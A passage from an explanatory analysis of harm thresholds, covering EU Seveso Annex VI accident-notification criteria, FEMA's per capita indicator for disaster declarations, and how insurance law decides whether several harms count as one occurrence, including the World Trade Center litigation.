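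Basing the duties on how much of a chemical such as chlorine is on site at one time makes sense for accidents, since a burst tank can release only what is in it. It would work poorly for the slow poisoning of a neighbourhood, where the yearly total would matter more. It also lets an operator avoid the duties by keeping smaller stocks and ordering more often. That reduces the worst possible accident at the site but puts more lorries carrying the chemical on public roads, where the directive does not apply.

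The rule also does not add quantities across sites. If two neighbouring companies each hold 6 tonnes of chlorine, both are below the threshold, although one company holding all 12 tonnes would be above it. Authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another, but only among sites that the directive already covers.

### When a government must notify the Commission

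Annex VI of the directive, *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, contains the threshold that applies after an accident. A government must notify the Commission of a major accident if it meets any one of these criteria:

- **Quantity:** a fire, explosion or accidental discharge involves at least 5 percent of the upper-tier quantity of a substance.
- **People:** one person dies, six people injured on the site each spend at least 24 hours in hospital, or one person from outside the site does so.
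- **Homes:** the accident makes at least one home outside the site unusable.
- **Evacuation:** people have to leave, or stay indoors, for more than two hours, and the number of people multiplied by the number of hours is at least 500.
- **Utilities:** people lose drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours, and the number of people multiplied by the number of hours is at least 1,000.
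- **Land:** there is permanent or long-term damage to half a hectare of protected habitat, or to 10 hectares of more widespread habitat, including farmland.
- **Water:** there is significant or long-term damage to 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or pond, or 2 hectares of delta, coastline or open sea. Significant damage to 1 hectare of groundwater also counts.
- **Property:** damage comes to at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it.
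- **Borders:** an accident directly involving a dangerous substance has effects in another country.

Annex VI applies only to major accidents. If a worker at a chemical plant falls off a ladder and dies, the government does not have to notify anyone under it, because no dangerous substance was involved.

Suppose a valve fails at a covered site and 300 kg of chlorine escapes. This is below the 1.25-tonne threshold, so the quantity alone does not require the government to notify the Commission. Firefighters move 120 people out of nearby houses. If everyone goes home after four hours, the total is 480 person-hours, below the threshold of 500, but a fifth hour would bring it to 600 and require notification. The government must also notify the Commission if one neighbour breathes the gas and spends 24 hours in hospital, however long the evacuation lasts.

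The two-hour minimum can produce odd results. If police tell 1,000 people to stay indoors for 90 minutes, the total is 1,500 person-hours, three times the 500 required, but it does not count because nobody stayed in for more than two hours. Telling 250 people to stay indoors for two hours and five minutes would meet the threshold, with a total of about 520. The drafters presumably wanted to exclude brief precautions, which emergency services should feel free to take.

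The person-hours tests aggregate harm across the victims of one accident, but Annex VI has no equivalent of the summation rule for combining different kinds of harm. An accident could release 1.2 tonnes of chlorine, put five workers in hospital for several days, cause €1.9 million of damage on the site and force 100 neighbours out of their homes for four hours. It would narrowly miss four criteria without meeting any. Adding fractions of a threshold is easier to justify for chlorine and ammonia, which both poison people through the lungs, than for hospital stays and euros. Still, most people would consider this accident worse than one the government would have to notify because it did €500,000 of damage to a neighbour's empty warehouse.

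#### Delayed harm and the quantity criterion

Although the definition of a major accident includes delayed danger, most of the Annex VI criteria measure harm that appears quickly. A child with chloracne might never need to spend 24 hours in hospital. Cancers would appear long after the one-year deadline for notifying the Commission. An accident that caused only these kinds of harm could meet none of the criteria based on injuries.

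The quantity criterion largely solves the problem because it does not require visible harm. A release of 30 kg of TCDD would be 600 times the 50-gram level, so a government would have to notify the Commission of another accident like Seveso even if every resident still seemed healthy. But the criterion still depends on somebody finding out which substance escaped and roughly how much.

In practice, the quantity of dangerous substance released accounts for much of the reporting. *Understanding our chemical accident risks*, Wood's analysis for the Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau, covers 140 major accidents at EU sites between January 2016 and October 2021. Governments reported 75 of them because of the quantity released, 38 because of property damage and 37 because of effects on human health. These groups overlap because an accident can meet several criteria.

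### Near misses

Under Annex VI, governments also "should" notify the Commission of accidents and near misses that meet none of the numerical criteria but that they regard as being "of particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents or limiting their consequences. For example, a storage tank might overfill because its alarm had been off for a month, and a passing worker might notice before anything ignites. Nobody is hurt and almost nothing escapes, but other operators with the same kind of tank could learn as much from this as from a fatal fire.

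So a government can share the lessons of an event without showing that the event was severe. However, the government decides which events are interesting enough, and "should" is weaker than the "must" for events that meet the numerical criteria.

Near misses are a substantial part of the evidence analysts use. Wood pooled 97 major accidents and 39 near misses and looked for their direct causes. The most common was a wrong procedure, in 29 cases. In one case, three safeguards failed: somebody had turned off the high-level alarm, the second alarm did not suit the position of the overflow valve, and the temperature detector missed the spill, perhaps because it was in the wrong place. Any operator can check its own tanks for these faults, whether or not the spill hurt anyone.

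### How many accidents governments report

Governments send their reports to the eMARS database, the electronic form of the Major Accident Reporting System that grew out of the 1982 directive. CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS* reports that analysts processed 178 accidents in the system's first ten years. The European Environment Agency took over responsibility for the database from the Commission's research centre in January 2026.

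According to the European Commission's 2025 report, 11,059 sites in the EU fell under the directive in 2022, of which about 43 percent were upper-tier. For the four years from 2019 to 2022, the database contained 87 published events:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 16 | 16 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Near misses | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

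In its conclusions, the European Commission gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for this period. This seems to be the 87 events divided over four years, which would count near misses as major accidents. The 62 major accidents alone average 15.5 a year, or roughly one for every 700 sites.

The Commission regards the low number as evidence that the directive works. It may well work, but the figures are weak evidence because they are incomplete and do not show how many accidents the same sites would have had without the directive.

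#### Late reports and missing reports

Much of the gap in the database comes from delay. The Commission left out accidents still under investigation, and it says reports can take six months to two years to arrive, so the fall from 24 major accidents in 2021 to six in 2022 is probably due mostly to missing reports. Wood, who found an average of 33 major accidents a year for 2014 to 2018, gave the same warning about recent years in her figures. The apparent improvement since then is also partly because the United Kingdom, which had about 8 percent of the sites, left the EU.

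The published record of deaths is also incomplete. The Commission's text counts 40 deaths in the four years, but its chart of deaths by year adds up to 24 and shows none in 2021. In July 2021, an explosion at a waste centre in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people and injured 31, according to Wood. One death is enough to require notification, so the accident almost certainly qualified. Its report may have been held back until an investigation finished.

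Such delays are not new. An analysis of the database that Certifico reposted on its website counted 490 accidents, mostly or entirely from 2000 to 2014, of which 101 were still unpublished. The published reports therefore left out about a fifth of the accidents that governments had already reported.

It is much harder to tell how many accidents governments never report, and neither Wood nor the Commission estimates the number. Wood's bureau also collects media stories about chemical accidents, and it found between 321 and 416 accidents a year in the EU and its close partner countries from 2018 to 2020. Those totals cannot be used to check eMARS, because they include accidents in transport and at sites the directive does not cover, and many of them were minor.

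Near misses are probably the largest omission. Every industry has far more of them than serious accidents, yet governments published only 24 alongside the 62 major accidents. Most governments evidently notify few of their own near misses. This doesn't necessarily break any rule, since they decide for themselves which ones have particular technical interest.

### Why the criteria are so much lower than the nuclear ones

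An accident has to meet only one of the criteria in Annex VI to require notification to the Commission, and one death is enough. This threshold is far lower than the one for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) in the United States, which requires both a substantial release and substantial damage.

The drafters could set the Annex VI criteria low mainly because notification leads only to a report, whereas an ENO determination weakens a company's position in court. Notifying the Commission of a minor accident takes some officials' time, but failing to notify it of an important one denies operators elsewhere the chance to correct the same fault. An operator also has little reason to dispute whether its accident qualifies.

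Evacuation could not make Three Mile Island an ENO, but a chemical plant accident that caused a comparable evacuation would pass the Directive's threshold of 500 person-hours almost at once. Eleven people staying away for two days would be enough. The government would then have to notify the Commission, even if no chemical had left the site.

A government may delay sending its analysis and recommendations if they could affect a court case, so the most disputed accidents may take the longest to yield lessons.

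A low threshold also does little for victims. The neighbour with asthma who spent a day in hospital gets neither compensation nor an advantage in court from the notification. The neighbour would have to sue under national law, perhaps with some help from eMARS, since the Commission must publish the non-confidential part of each report. For environmental damage, the legislators referred to a separate EU directive on liability. They left open whether operators should have to carry insurance, and said only that the Commission may examine the question.

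## How damage thresholds guide disaster declarations in the United States

When the President declares a major disaster in the United States, the federal government normally covers 75 percent of the cost of clearing debris and repairing public property. Without a declaration, the state and its towns have to find most of the money themselves. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) compares the damage with a threshold before it advises the President, who can disregard both the advice and the threshold.

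### From the governor's request to the President's decision

A governor who wants federal aid sends a request to FEMA, which evaluates it and makes a recommendation to the President. Under the Stafford Act, the President may declare a major disaster after finding that the disaster is more than the state and affected local governments can handle and that they need federal help. Tribal governments can also apply, and FEMA evaluates their requests under separate guidance.

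The legal test is therefore about capacity, and Congress attached no amount of damage to it. FEMA supplied the amount itself.

The President can authorise two main kinds of aid. Public Assistance pays state and local governments and some non-profit bodies for debris removal, emergency measures and the repair of roads, bridges, sewers and public buildings. Individual Assistance goes to households. FEMA weighs different factors for each under the federal regulation *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* (eCFR). For households, it looks mainly at the state's ability to raise revenue and at uninsured property losses. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, describes FEMA's measure for households as the state's cost-to-capacity ratio. The per capita indicator, which gets most of the attention, applies only to Public Assistance.

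### One dollar per resident

FEMA began using the indicator informally in 1986 and set it at $1 per state resident, according to its *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020). Average personal income was $11,687 a year in the latest figures FEMA had, and officials thought $1 of that was a reasonable amount for a state to contribute to a disaster. One dollar per resident was also close to 0.1 percent of states' general fund spending.

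FEMA multiplies the indicator by the state's population at the latest decennial census and compares the result with the estimated cost of public assistance, including the state's share. FEMA and state officials usually estimate this cost together by surveying the damage. For fiscal 2026, the indicator was $1.94 per resident, so Wisconsin, which had 5,893,718 residents in 2020, had a threshold of about $11.4 million, as listed in Wisconsin Emergency Management's *2026 Fiscal Year Damage Threshold for Disaster Assistance*.

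The 2026 figure is almost certainly $1.94, although *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (Ors, 2026), written for the National League of Cities, gives $1.97. FEMA raised the indicator by 3.4 percent to $2.01 from 1 October 2026, according to the summary of its Federal Register notice in PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). A 3.4 percent rise from $1.94 gives $2.01, but from $1.97 it would give $2.04.

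| Fiscal year | Indicator | Threshold in a state of 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1999 | $1.00 | $10.0 million |
| 2019 | $1.50 | $15.0 million |
| 2025 | $1.89 | $18.9 million |
| 2026 | $1.94 | $19.4 million |
| 2027 (from 1 October 2026) | $2.01 | $20.1 million |
| Proposed in May 2026 | $2.99 | $29.9 million |

Because the threshold rises with population, the same flood can qualify as a disaster in one state but not in another. At $1.94 a resident, a flood that does $10 million of damage to public property is about nine times the threshold in Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 people, but about an eighth of the threshold in California, which has 39.5 million. The threshold differs because it tests a state's capacity, and California's government can absorb $10 million much more easily. But a small Californian town could lose its only bridge in a flood that falls far below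 the state's threshold.

In 1999 FEMA also set a minimum of $1 million in damage for any Public Assistance declaration, an amount it thought even the least populous states could cover. It has never raised the minimum, while the per capita indicator has risen to $1.94. At that rate, the minimum matters only in places with fewer than about 515,000 people. Every state has more than that, so the minimum now affects only the smaller territories, such as Guam.

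The indicator also creates a sharp jump in federal aid. Suppose a state has 10 million people and the President follows the indicator exactly. If a storm costs $19.3 million, the state and its towns pay all of it. If it costs $19.5 million, the federal government pays three-quarters, leaving them with about $4.9 million. The extra $200,000 of damage saves them more than $14 million, which gives a governor a strong reason to keep looking for more damage.

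FEMA uses a second per capita threshold for the largest disasters. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets it at $189 for disasters declared in 2026, or $1.89 billion for a state of 10 million people. Above that level, FEMA recommends raising the federal share from 75 percent to as much as 90 percent.

### The other factors

FEMA considers five more factors for Public Assistance, and any other information it thinks relevant.

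FEMA also considers how concentrated the damage is. Damage in one locality has sometimes reached tens or even hundreds of dollars per resident while the statewide average stayed low, so FEMA may recommend aid for a disaster below the statewide indicator. It also publishes a countywide indicator, which was $4.86 per resident in fiscal 2026. Menominee County, Wisconsin, has 4,255 residents, so its threshold was $20,679.

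FEMA subtracts insurance coverage that was in force, or that the law required, from the expected assistance. If the storm in the state of 10 million did $22 million of damage and insurance should have covered $4 million, FEMA would count $18 million, which is below the threshold.

FEMA also considers whether the state's own precautions reduced the damage. A strict building code might keep losses just below the indicator, and without this factor the state would lose federal aid because it had prepared well. The remaining factors are the state's recent disasters and the help available from other federal programmes.

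The factors for Public Assistance, including the per capita indicator, do not take deaths into account. For Individual Assistance, the number of people missing, injured or dead "may indicate a heightened need" for federal help.

### Three storms of $12 million

Suppose three storms strike a state of 10 million people in March, May and August, and each does $12 million of damage to public property. Each costs $1.20 per resident, well below the $1.94 indicator. A single storm that did the combined $36 million of damage would cost $3.60 per resident, nearly twice the indicator.

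FEMA's factor for recent multiple disasters is meant to help in this situation. Under it, FEMA reviews the previous twelve months, including disasters that the President declared, those that only the governor declared, and how much of its own money the state has spent. When FEMA assesses the August storm, it can take account of the $24 million of damage from March and May.

The regulation does not direct FEMA to add the three amounts together and compare $36 million with $19.4 million. It assigns no number to the factor, so a governor cannot know in advance how much difference two earlier storms will make. The factor also covers only the previous twelve months. If the first storm had come in July of the previous year, the August request would rest on two storms instead of three.

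Even a sympathetic decision to declare the August storm a disaster would leave the state to pay for the damage from March and May, because Public Assistance pays only to repair what the declared disaster damaged.

| Case | Federal government pays | State and towns pay |
|---|---|---|
| One storm of $36 million, declared | $27 million | $9 million |
| Three storms of $12 million, none declared | nothing | $36 million |
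| Three storms of $12 million, only the last declared | $9 million | $27 million |

So the factor relaxes the threshold for the latest storm, but it does not combine the damage from all three storms. A state would do much better if officials treated storms in close succession as a single incident.

In the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018, Congress directed FEMA to give "greater consideration" to recent multiple disasters and to local damage. FEMA responded in May 2019 by telling its regional administrators to include fuller information about both in their recommendations. It left the regulation's wording unchanged because it considered the regulation flexible enough, but it asked the public whether the factor for repeated disasters needed revision.

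For Individual Assistance, FEMA asks for the state's disaster history over the previous 24 months, because earlier disasters may have used up money and volunteers that would otherwise help households.

### How much the indicator binds the President

The indicator has been a good guide to past decisions. Presidents declared 589 major disasters between 2005 and 2014, and the damage exceeded the state's threshold in 494 of them (84 percent). They declared the other 95 even though the damage did not exceed the threshold.

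FEMA cites these figures as evidence of a strong correlation between reaching the threshold and receiving aid. The evidence is weaker than FEMA suggests because the figures include only disasters that the President declared. They show that few of the states that received aid had damage below the threshold, but not how often states above it were refused.

Arizona's recent experience suggests that FEMA can refuse a request even when the damage exceeds the threshold. In September 2025, floods in and around the towns of Globe and Miami killed three people. *Arizona deserves to know why FEMA denied Globe*, an opinion column in the Arizona Daily Star, reports that the state first estimated the damage to public infrastructure at $33.5 million and later at about $96 million. *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025*, from the Maryland Department of Emergency Management, gives a threshold of $1.89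 per resident for that fiscal year, or roughly $13.5 million for the 7.15 million or so residents Arizona had at the last census. FEMA still refused the request, concluding that the damage was not beyond the state's capabilities, and Arizona has no further appeal.

The governor and FEMA disagree about whether the damage met the threshold, and FEMA may have accepted much less damage than the state claimed. But the columnist's main complaint holds either way. The threshold is only an indicator. The legal test is whether the disaster exceeds the state's capacity to respond, and the columnist could find no published method by which FEMA judges that capacity. A state can therefore meet the threshold and still fail the capacity test without learning by how much.

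Party politics may also influence the decisions. In the first year of his second term, President Trump approved 23 percent of requests from states with Democratic leadership and 89 percent of requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, according to Politico findings reported in Public News Service's *Colorado extreme weather survivor urges new Congress to act* (2026). The Associated Press found that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states and that approvals were taking longer, according to Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026).

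These approval rates do not account for the size of each disaster, so weaker requests could explain some of the 66-percentage-point gap, but one party's states would have had to submit a great many weak requests to explain all of it. The Arizona columnist points out, however, that Arizona voted for Trump in 2024 and that Vermont, which has a Republican governor, was also refused after a flood. Neither is a strong counterexample to Politico's figures, because Arizona has a Democratic governor and neither state has two Republican senators.

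The President may lawfully consider much more than damage, and the Stafford Act provides only that the President "may" declare a disaster. The damage threshold helps governors judge roughly when a request is worth making, but meeting it does not entitle them to aid.

### Attempts to raise the indicator

FEMA kept the indicator at $1 until 1999, while consumer prices rose by 51 percent. In 1998 it considered raising the indicator to $1.51 to catch up, but decided against it after hearing from state emergency officials. From 1999 it adjusted the indicator for inflation every year, but it started from $1, so every later figure leaves out the previous thirteen years of inflation. By fiscal 2019 the indicator was $1.50. It would have been $2.32 if FEMA had adjusted it from the beginning.

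Incomes and state budgets have grown faster than prices, so the threshold has also fallen relative to them. Delaware's threshold fell from about 0.063 percent of its budget in 1987 to about 0.032 percent in 2018. GAO considered the indicator artificially low. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that about a third of the damage estimates it reviewed would have fallen short of the threshold if the indicator had risen with inflation since 1983.

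In December 2020, FEMA proposed a rule that would have added the missing inflation adjustment, raised the $1 million minimum and used yearly population estimates. It would also have adjusted each state's indicator for its total taxable resources, a Treasury estimate of the income a state could tax, so a richer state would have had a higher threshold than a poorer one with the same population.

FEMA argued that the low threshold discouraged states from saving for disasters, and that in less populous states a washed-out dirt road or one damaged building could be enough for a declaration. It was also worried that smaller disasters were tying up its staff. Nearly 30 percent of its workforce was already working on them at the start of the 2017 disaster season. When Hurricane Harvey reached Texas, the agency had 692 open disaster and emergency declarations.

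The proposal never took effect. FEMA has suspended plans to change the Public Assistance test more than once after heavy criticism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026).

#### The Review Council's proposal

The FEMA Review Council, which President Trump set up in January 2025, revived the idea in the final report it approved on 7 May 2026. It recommended raising the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99, again to account for inflation between 1986 and 1999. The threshold for a state of 10 million people would rise from $19.4 million to $29.9 million.

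The council calculated that 29 percent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the higher indicator. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* reports that those disasters represented $1.5 billion. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* puts the effect at about 16 fewer declarations a year and $113 million in annual federal spending that states and towns would have paid instead. The 29 percent is close to the third that the inspector general found years earlier, so it is probably about right as a measure of how many disasters fall below the higher indicator.

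The estimate is less reliable as a forecast of how many states would lose aid. It concerns only the indicator, and a President could still declare some of these disasters, as Presidents did 95 times in the decade to 2014. It also does not account for states that might respond by looking harder for damage.

The savings would also be small, at about $7 million for each declaration avoided. Diario Libre's *Informe alerta de caída de hasta 50 % en fondos federales* (2026) describes a Florida Policy Institute study which found that Florida alone received $16.18 billion in federal reimbursements for storm damage from 2023 and 2024. That is about $8 billion a year, some seventy times what the higher threshold would save nationwide each year. The study's author, Ethan Frey, was more concerned about the council's plan to limit the federal share to 50 percent, which he estimated would have cost Florida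 an additional $3.5 billion over five storms. A higher threshold would do much more to free FEMA's staff than to reduce its spending.

A $7 million saving for the federal government can still be a serious loss for the places that have to cover it. State emergency officials told reporters that they lacked the staff and funds to handle worsening floods, storms and fires. Ors expects smaller and rural communities to have the most difficulty qualifying. Supporters reply that states would prepare better if they expected to pay. Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policies, made this argument to reporters, and FEMA made much the same one in 2020. The two sides mostly agree that states rely on federal money, but they disagree about whether states would build up their own reserves before the next flood or go without repairs after it.

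The council also wants to replace reimbursement for each repair with an immediate lump sum, based on the characteristics of the hazard and the number of people affected. Officials might use a hurricane's category, an earthquake's magnitude or the amount of rain instead of surveying the damage. Payments would be faster but could fit the damage less well, since a weak storm can destroy a poor county's old drainage system while a strong one does little harm to well-built suburbs. The change would also tie aid more closely to single events, because dollar losses from several storms can be added together but their hurricane categories can't.

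### Minimum annual spending by states

The council proposed that states also have to spend a minimum amount each year before the federal government considers helping them. This would make the test more like the yearly deductible in a health insurance policy, where the patient pays the first part of the year's bills, however many illnesses they come from.

A true annual deductible would remove the problem of the three storms. Suppose the state of 10 million people had to pay the first $19.4 million of disaster costs each year, and the federal government paid 75 percent of the rest. Three storms costing $12 million each would leave $16.6 million above the deductible. The federal government would pay $12.45 million of that, and the state and its towns would pay $23.55 million in all, the same as for a single $36 million storm.

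The cliff would disappear too, because a little extra damage would bring only a little extra aid. But large single storms would become more expensive for the state. It now pays $9 million of a declared $36 million storm, and the deductible would add $14.55 million. The change would benefit states with frequent small storms at the expense of those with a rare large hurricane.

As the American Planning Association describes it, the council's minimum would instead be an additional condition, on top of the higher indicator. The state with three storms might meet the annual minimum by paying for the repairs in March and May, and still get nothing for August because that storm cost only $12 million, less than the indicator. A low yearly total could therefore disqualify the state, but a high one would not make up for a storm below the indicator. The effect would depend largely on how officials wrote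 the details, which the council left vague.

### What has happened since May 2026

FEMA could change the indicator without Congress, although other parts of the council's plan would need legislation. At the start of fiscal 2027, FEMA had not adopted the $2.99 figure and instead made the ordinary inflation adjustment to $2.01. In August 2026, the regulation still contained the 1999 test and the $1 million minimum.

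In September 2025, a House committee approved H.R. 4669, a bill that would fundamentally reform FEMA. No one had introduced a matching bill in the Senate when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the House bill in May 2026.

Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* reports, from a recording that Politico obtained, that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state emergency managers that every state must have "appropriate financial reserves" to begin recovery without waiting for a federal declaration. He hoped that states would become more capable and that there would be fewer declarations as a result. A FEMA report published a few days earlier had found that state disaster agencies were typically short of staff and money.

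Brown (2026) found in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that states did not know what support they could count on. This uncertainty may matter more to a governor than whether the threshold is $2.01 or $2.99, because a state can budget for a higher threshold if it knows that the President will follow it.

### Disasters that damage little public property

The indicator works best for storms, floods and earthquakes, which damage public property. Other disasters can be just as severe but cause little of the damage it measures.

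A drought can legally be a major disaster, but it does little damage to public property. If a drought destroys $500 million of maize in a state of 10 million people, farmers bear most of the loss, and the roads and sewers still work. The damage is more than 25 times the state's $19.4 million threshold, but the costs that FEMA counts could still fall below it.

Extreme heat fares even worse. Congress did not name it among its examples of catastrophes, although others can qualify. Suppose a week of extreme heat kills 300 people in the same state, and ambulance overtime and cooling centres cost $4 million. That is 40 cents per resident, about a fifth of the indicator. FEMA could consider the deaths as other relevant information, or when it decides on aid to households. But the main factor in household aid, besides the state's finances, is uninsured damage to homes and belongings, and heat seldom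 causes much of that.

Slow contamination, such as old pipes leaching lead into a city's drinking water for two years, probably falls outside the definition of a major disaster, whatever it costs. The governor would have to seek an emergency declaration instead.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how broadly officials can interpret the idea of an event. Despite the earlier doubts about outbreaks of disease, FEMA treated the pandemic as an "incident", which ended on 11 May 2023, according to a notice on FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds*. FEMA kept offering help with funeral costs until 30 September 2025. The people who died had caught the virus from different people, in different places, over more than three years, but officials could name a common cause for the deaths and give the incident an end date. They could not have done either for most of the illness that builds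 up slowly around a factory.

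## Deciding whether harm came from one event or several

Applying a per-event threshold requires deciding which harms belong to the same event. FEMA treated more than three years of Covid-19 deaths as one incident, but it would normally treat three storms that strike a state between March and August as three incidents. The main grounds for treating separate harms as one event are a common cause, closeness in time and place, and a formal declaration. Much of the detailed reasoning comes from insurance disputes, because insurers sell cover "per occurrence" and the number of occurrences can change the payout by billions of dollars.

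Counting several harms as one event does not always favour the victim. Suppose a company's warehouse insurance has a $1 million deductible per occurrence and pays at most $100 million per occurrence. Fires break out at two warehouses on the same night. If each fire does $3 million of damage, the company recovers $5 million if the fires count as one occurrence and $4 million if they count as two. If each does $80 million of damage, it recovers $100 million for one occurrence and $158 million for two.

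The Price-Anderson Act sets a severity threshold for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" and caps liability for each incident. If a reactor leaked twice, its neighbours would want officials to treat the leaks as one event if only their combined harm met the threshold. They would want the leaks treated as separate incidents if the total damage exceeded the cap.

### Joining harms by their cause

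Sixteen countries, most of them European, have agreed to count nuclear releases with the same cause as one incident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. According to the official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the occurrence need not be an accident or anything out of the ordinary. The occurrences in a series must fall within "a certain period of time", but the commentary does not specify how long. If a release stops and later resumes, both parts count as one incident if they come from a single phenomenon.

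The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated the Three Mile Island accident as having ended on 9 May 1979, and would have counted any excessive release during the clean-up as a new incident. Under this wording, a judge could instead treat the accident and a later release as one event, because both came from the same damaged reactor. The operator could reply that the clean-up workers had caused the later release by a separate mistake, perhaps years afterwards.

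The UK Government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), the text of another nuclear treaty, has the same formula. It also covers the cost of preventive measures when an occurrence creates a "grave and imminent threat" of damage, so the cost of an evacuation could qualify even if almost no radiation escaped.

The words "same origin" do not specify how far back to look for a cause. Suppose a plant has two leaks in the same year, one from a corroded pipe and one from a faulty valve, after managers cancelled both repairs to save money. The leaks have one origin if the origin is the decision to cancel the repairs, and two if it is the equipment.

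#### Counting causes or counting effects

Courts in insurance cases can count either causes or effects. If a driver falls asleep and hits three parked cars, there is one cause and three effects. Most American courts count causes, but they must still choose which cause in a long chain matters.

New York's courts look for an unfortunate event that nobody foresaw. In a 1959 case, two walls built by the same contractors in adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart during unusually heavy rain. The insurer argued that the rain caused all the damage, so there was only one accident. The court counted two because the walls belonged to separate buildings, different workers might have built them at different times, and the flooding in one building would not have flooded the second if the second building's wall had been sound.

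The court looked no further back than the walls because this was liability insurance, and the contractors had to pay for their own negligence, not for the weather. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied the New York test to a truck whose dump box hit a highway overpass and came off. Other accidents followed soon after, and the court counted three accidents, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015).

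The question is different for insurance on a company's own property, which covers outside dangers such as snow and fire, whoever is at fault. In a case about a mining company, heavy snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart. The jury found two occurrences, and the appeal court upheld the verdict because the collapses were not necessarily a "single, continuous event". Insurers likewise treated the four hurricanes that struck Florida in 2004 as four occurrences, according to a press report reproduced by the law firm Proskauer.

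### One attack or two at the World Trade Center

In July 2001 Silverstein Properties, which had won a 99-year lease of the World Trade Center in New York, arranged property insurance of about $3.5 billion per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. On 11 September terrorists flew two hijacked airliners into the towers, sixteen minutes apart, and destroyed both. The loss was far above $3.5 billion, so the company could collect up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

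Only one insurer had issued a final policy by then. The others had issued binders (short temporary contracts), which did not define "occurrence". For each insurer, the courts had to work out which definition the two sides had in mind when they agreed to the binder.

Silverstein's insurance broker, Willis, had sent many of the insurers a draft form that defined an occurrence as all losses from "one cause or ... one series of similar causes", added together "irrespective of the period of time or area". Willis had written the definition broadly so that its client would not have to pay several deductibles after a run of related losses. Once the loss exceeded the limit, the same wording protected the insurers, which the appeal judge, Walker (2006), called a "perverse effect" in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*.

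In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), the appeal court ruled that three insurers had agreed to Willis's form, under which two crashes in a single coordinated plan were one occurrence. It could not settle the question for Travelers, an insurer whose own form did not define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that New York law defined the term by the direct physical cause of the loss, which would make each plane a separate occurrence. The court found no uniform meaning of "occurrence" in New York law and thought a reasonable jury could see either two impacts or one planned attack.

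The jury trial had two phases:

- In the first phase, the jury decided only which insurers had agreed to Willis's form. It found that nine of the twelve insurers taking part had done so, along with all twenty syndicates from the Lloyd's of London market. They owed money for one occurrence. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006), from the law firm that represented Swiss Re, dates the verdict for that insurer to 3 May 2004, after ten weeks of trial.
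- In the second phase, the jury considered the three insurers who had lost and six others who had never claimed to be using the form. On 6 December 2004 it found that all nine had agreed to cover the attacks as two occurrences. This was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to Pasich (2005), in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*.

Allianz, one of the nine, was the insurer with a final policy. Its definition covered a "series of losses, disasters or casualties arising out of one event", which the appeal court had earlier called similar to Willis's wording. The jury still found two occurrences. Even a written definition that groups related losses together does not settle the number of occurrences if people can disagree about what the "one event" was.

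In 2006 the appeal court upheld both sets of verdicts, so the destruction of the towers legally counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. Silverstein had complained that the verdicts were inconsistent, but the court replied that the forms served different interests and, "not surprisingly, yielded different results" (Claims Journal, 2006).

Silverstein could collect at most $4.68 billion (JURIST, *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached*, 2007), about a third more than the limit for one occurrence. In May 2007, the last seven insurers agreed to pay the $2 billion still in dispute (Murdock, *WTC Insurance Claims Settled*, 2007). The dispute had held up financing for three of the new towers.

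### Joining harms by time and place

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against disasters that cause thousands of claims at once. Arguing about the cause of every claim would be slow, so the contracts usually limit an occurrence by time and area. In a typical clause from Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts*, the losses must arise from one event, fall within one US state or Canadian province and its neighbours, and happen within 168 consecutive hours (one week). The time limit, called the hours clause, is usually 72 or 168 hours, according to the Singapore Reinsurers' Association's *Hours Clause*.

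A storm may last longer than the clause allows. Suppose the limit is 72 hours and the insurer bears the first £10 million of each occurrence. A storm lasts six days and costs the insurer £5 million on the first day, then £10 million, £20 million, £25 million, £10 million and £5 million, which comes to £75 million. Contracts often let the insurer choose when the 72 hours start, and the choice affects how much it recovers:

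| How the insurer divides the storm | Recovery if reinsurers pay everything above £10 million | Recovery if reinsurers pay at most £30 million per occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence of £75 million (no hours clause) | £65 million | £30 million |
| Days 1 to 3 (£35 million) and days 4 to 6 (£40 million) | £55 million | £55 million |
| Days 2 to 4 (£55 million) and days 5 to 6 (£15 million), leaving out day 1 | £50 million | £35 million |

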